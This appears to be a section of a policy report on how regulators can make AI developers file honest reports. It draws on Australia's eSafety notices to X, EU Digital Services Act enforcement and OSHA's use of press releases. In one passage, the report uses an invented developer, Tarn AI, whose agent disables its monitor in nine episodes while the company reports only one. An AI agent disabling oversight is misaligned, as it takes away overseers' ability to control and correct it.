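Persuasion comes first because it takes little staff time, leaving more for the companies that resist. It also avoids antagonising companies that meant to comply, whose managers may treat the regulator as an opponent after a fine for an honest mistake. But a company has a reason to settle early if it expects the regulator to keep escalating, and without that expectation it can ignore persuasion as it would any other letter. The regulator also needs steps between a letter and a ban. If those are its only options, a large company will guess,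 probably correctly, that nobody will ban its product over a late report.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black set out several objections in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). A regulator that meets a company once every few years has little chance to respond to its behavior. The regulator must also work out whether a company failed because it couldn't comply, and needs help, or because it wouldn't, and needs a penalty. Starting with persuasion may be unwise if the next failure could be catastrophic.

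An authority that oversees a few dozen AI developers will meet each of them often, but the developers' motives will be harder to judge. Regulators of large online platforms are in a similar position, and two of these regulators have been sending questions for several years.

### Australia's questions about child abuse material

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order online services to report on how they meet the government's safety expectations. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, the Commissioner sent the first notices on child sexual abuse material to seven services in August 2022 and to five more in February 2023. One of the five was Twitter, which merged into X Corp before its answers were due.

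X replied on the deadline, 29 March 2023, but skipped some of the 31 questions and answered others only in part. eSafety listed the gaps in a letter on 6 April, and X sent supplementary answers on 5 May. Cosoleto's *Elon Musk's X Corp loses court challenge* reports that eSafety fined the company A$610,500 that October. X argued in court that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter, and lost in October 2024. It appealed and lost on every ground the following year, according to eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*. X then admitted the breach and agreed to a penalty of A$650,000, close to the maximum of A$687,500, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, Wheelahan approved the deal in May 2026 so that the penalty would be "a real deterrent" and more than a cost of doing business.

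X supplied the missing answers within a month of eSafety's letter, three years before the court imposed its penalty. So a specific list of gaps, sent by a regulator that could impose a fine, was enough to get these answers, and the penalty could only influence later ones. Assuming X didn't also pay the original fine, three years of litigation added about A$140,000 to its bill, plus its own lawyers' fees, which is very little for a company of its size.

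The case also did not test whether X's answers were accurate. When eSafety sued, it alleged that X had failed to answer some questions "truthfully and accurately", but X admitted only to missing and incomplete answers. X also admitted that it could have answered the questions, so eSafety did not have to prove this in court.

In July 2024, eSafety ordered eight services to report every six months for two years. In the first round, Apple and YouTube didn't say how many user reports of child abuse they had received, and Apple and Google didn't say how many trust and safety staff they had (eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*). eSafety said Apple and YouTube weren't tracking user reports. The duty X broke requires a company to answer only as far as it is able to. If the newer notices have the same limit, a company can avoid a question by not collecting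 the data.

Evidence on conduct is better because eSafety asked the same companies about the same practices in each round. The table gives four examples from eSafety's first report and its *Periodic notice Report 2* and *Periodic notice Report 3*.

| Practice | July–December 2024 | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft detects live abuse in Teams video calls | No | No | Yes |
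| Discord blocks links to known abuse material | No | No | Yes |
| Discord scans language for signs of sexual extortion | Trial | Stopped | No |
| Apple scans language for signs of sexual extortion | No | No | No |

Snap also cut the median time its moderators took to deal with a report of abuse material from 90 minutes to 11. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, called the second round's improvements "more incremental than monumental", according to eSafety.

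The companies reported these changes themselves, and eSafety had no comparison group of similar companies it didn't question. Australia was also introducing mandatory codes on the same material, so the reporting demands may explain only part of the changes. But the repeated questions let eSafety see when a company went backwards. Discord said it had dropped its trial because the tool wasn't accurate enough, and a single report in 2024 would have recorded only the trial.

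### Europe's requests to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the European Commission question the largest online platforms and search engines, and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. The Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* recorded 76 information requests by 6 November 2026, counting a request about both Facebook and Instagram as two. The real total is higher, because the list has 50 requests for 2024 but the Commission said it sent about 100 that year, according to Euronews (2025).

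Twenty-three services received at least one of the listed requests, and the Commission later opened formal proceedings against 12 of them. By the end of November 2026, it had accepted binding commitments from four services and fined three, with AliExpress in both groups.

| Case | First listed request | Proceedings | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | October 2023 | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 26 months |
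| Temu | June 2024 | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 23 months |
| AliExpress | November 2023 | March 2024 | June 2025 | Commitments, June 2025; €550 million fine, July 2026 | 32 months |
| Facebook and Instagram | October 2023 | April 2024 | October 2025 | Commitments, November 2026 | 37 months |
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | April 2024 | None | Commitments, August 2024 | Under 4 months |

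The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives the date of Meta's commitments. The totals are rough because the first request to a company may have been about a different subject than the final decision.

For the three companies it fined, the Commission took 2 to 4 months to open proceedings, 7 to 15 more to reach preliminary findings and another 10 to 17 to impose the fine. It took much longer to open proceedings against some services. Snapchat received five requests over 23 months before the Commission opened proceedings in March 2026. An AI developer could replace a model several times in the two or three years it takes to impose a fine.

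The case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, moved much faster. The Commission opened proceedings five days after its request and said it intended to order interim measures, which would have applied while the investigation continued. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days. Giving up one feature was probably much easier than making the changes the Commission wanted from AliExpress, but the quick response suggests that a smaller sanction can be more persuasive than a large one if it would take effect much sooner.

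The fines on X and AliExpress weren't for ignoring questions. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, found that the Commission cited X's answers throughout its 183-page decision. The Commission also used evidence X didn't control, including a French study that found only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of users in X's public advertising archive. When the Commission tested the archive itself, each report took over three minutes, even an empty one.

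AliExpress's fine came closer to punishing a company for a report with little substance. According to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, the company's risk assessment didn't realistically compare the number of moderators with their workload, and relied on a single measure that couldn't show whether illegal products were still appearing. The Commission also fined AliExpress for failing to reduce the risk, so the decision doesn't show what fine a poor assessment alone would have brought.

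Eleven services received requests and faced no proceedings. They may have given good answers, or the Commission may have had other priorities. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Commission doesn't publish the answers. One of the 11 is Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In March 2024, the Commission asked Bing and seven other services about the risks of generative AI, and it later made its questions to Microsoft binding (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission investigation into 6 very large online platforms*). OpenAI now faces this process too, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026.

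### One press release or 210 inspections

Publicity can itself be a sanction. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplace penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the penalty.

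The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that other workplaces within about five kilometres had 73% fewer violations after a press release. Injuries fell too. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. In slides for a talk with the same title, Johnson (2022) adds that similar workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected them.

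The effect is large mainly because one press release reaches many employers. On those figures, it would take about 280 workplaces, each improving 75% as much as an inspected one, to match 210 inspections. If a press release about one AI developer had the same effect on each of ten competitors, it would replace only seven or eight inspections, though it would still take less work than carrying them out.

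The effect also depended on who could act on the news. Workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak, and Johnson concluded that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. AI developers have few unions, but their researchers are hard to replace and can easily find other work. Business customers could also refuse to buy from a company that hides incidents. But many employees own shares in their company and would lose money if bad publicity lowered its value. Large developers are also in the news constantly, so people would learn less from a press release about a missing report than from the only story that month about a local factory.

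Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, doubts that the effect of publicity lasts. He also points out in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* that a company with many small violations could escape publicity because no single penalty was big enough. An AI regulator that publicised only dramatic incidents would similarly miss a developer that filed vague reports year after year.

Australia's experience suggests that publicity works less well when compliance requires a major change. eSafety criticised Apple by name in 2022 and in each of the three later rounds, and Apple still wasn't scanning messages for sexual extortion. Apple encrypts those messages so that it can't read them, and scanning them would be a much bigger change than fixing the kind of hazard OSHA inspectors find. Publicity would probably also work less well for getting AI developers to fully account for their copyrighted training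 data.

### Design choices and their costs

| Choice | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Vague answers that nobody can call incomplete | Companies stop thinking beyond the boxes |
| Deadline | Endless delay | The authority loses credibility if it does nothing afterwards |
| Public list of non-responders | Quiet refusal | A mistake harms a company that owed no report |
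| Penalties scaled to turnover | Treating a fine as a minor expense | Companies have more reason to fight in court |
| Protection for candid incident reports | Hiding incidents to avoid a penalty | Some serious failures go unpunished |
| Early first sanction | The belief that the authority is bluffing | A lost case helps every other company resist |

eSafety's questions show what a good template can do. Most began by asking for a yes, a no or a number and then asked for an explanation. This let eSafety tell X exactly which parts were missing, and the court's order lists them by number. But a template can also ask for the wrong things. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 18 disclosure policies by Archon Fung and others, which found that public disclosures often fail because the information is poor or companies find loopholes. An authority should therefore ask the people who will use the reports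 what they need, and revise the form when it learns that companies are evading a question.

A public list works best for documents that companies must publish anyway, such as training-data summaries, because anyone can check whether the list is right. The authority could warn each company privately and allow two weeks for corrections. It couldn't make a similar list for incidents that outsiders never see.

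Scaling penalties to turnover would have made a big difference in Australia, where X's penalty was hundreds of times smaller than its European fine, although the two cases concerned different breaches. Larger penalties give companies more reason to litigate, but small ones don't guarantee a quick settlement either. X spent years in court over its A$610,500 penalty.

Protection for candid reports should cover the incident but not lies about it. Tarn AI, the invented developer, could avoid a penalty for letting its agent disable the monitor if it reported all nine episodes on time, but it would still face the full penalty for reporting only one. The authority could also keep sensitive details confidential. The Australian court sealed X's answers because they could have helped abusers avoid detection, but it still disclosed that they were incomplete. These protections would not shield Tarn from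 private lawsuits.

A first sanction should come early, because investors responded to insider-trading laws only once someone had been prosecuted. But first sanctions tend to be lenient. The Australian court took into account that this was Twitter's first such notice, and the Commission reduced AliExpress's fine partly because the DSA was new. Other companies can therefore learn more from a first case about the chance of a penalty than about its size. The authority should pick a breach that is easy to prove, such as a missing summary, at a company large enough for its competitors to notice. Fining a small open-source laboratory would be quicker, but the largest developers would learn very little from it.

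### The case against stronger enforcement

Stronger enforcement could make reports worse by making companies' lawyers more cautious, particularly if the authority uses a company's answers against it, as the Commission did with X. A penalty for incomplete answers limits this effect, but it can't force a company to volunteer information nobody asked for. For example, Discord's explanation of why it dropped its extortion tool is useful to other companies but embarrassing to Discord, and eSafety would soon stop receiving such admissions if it fined companies for them.

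Alaphilippe (2026) reports in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission refused to publish its decision against X, partly on the grounds that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. But withholding a decision also keeps other platforms from learning what the Commission considers an adequate answer. X had complained that it needed more guidance on the Act, and a published decision would have provided some. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision anyway.

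The same report is a heavier burden for a small company. If a template takes 400 hours to complete, a developer with 5,000 employees could easily absorb the work, but a laboratory with five would lose one of them for ten weeks. The DSA avoids this problem by applying its strictest duties only to the largest services, and the Commission ended Stripchat's designation once it had too few users to qualify. The EU's training-data summary requirement has no such threshold, though small developers were among the first to publish summaries. An authority could give small companies a shorter form and more time without excusing large ones.

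Companies may also release products later, or not at all, in places with strict rules. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back several new features in the EU that year, including its AI system, because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Those rules could have forced Apple to change how its products work, whereas a reporting demand mostly requires a company to describe what it has already done. Writing up tests that a developer has already run shouldn't delay a release by much, and if it hasn't tested its model, the delay might be worthwhile because the tests could find something that matters to users. Delay is a stronger objection when the authority causes it, for instance by publishing its template just before the duty begins, as the AI Office did.
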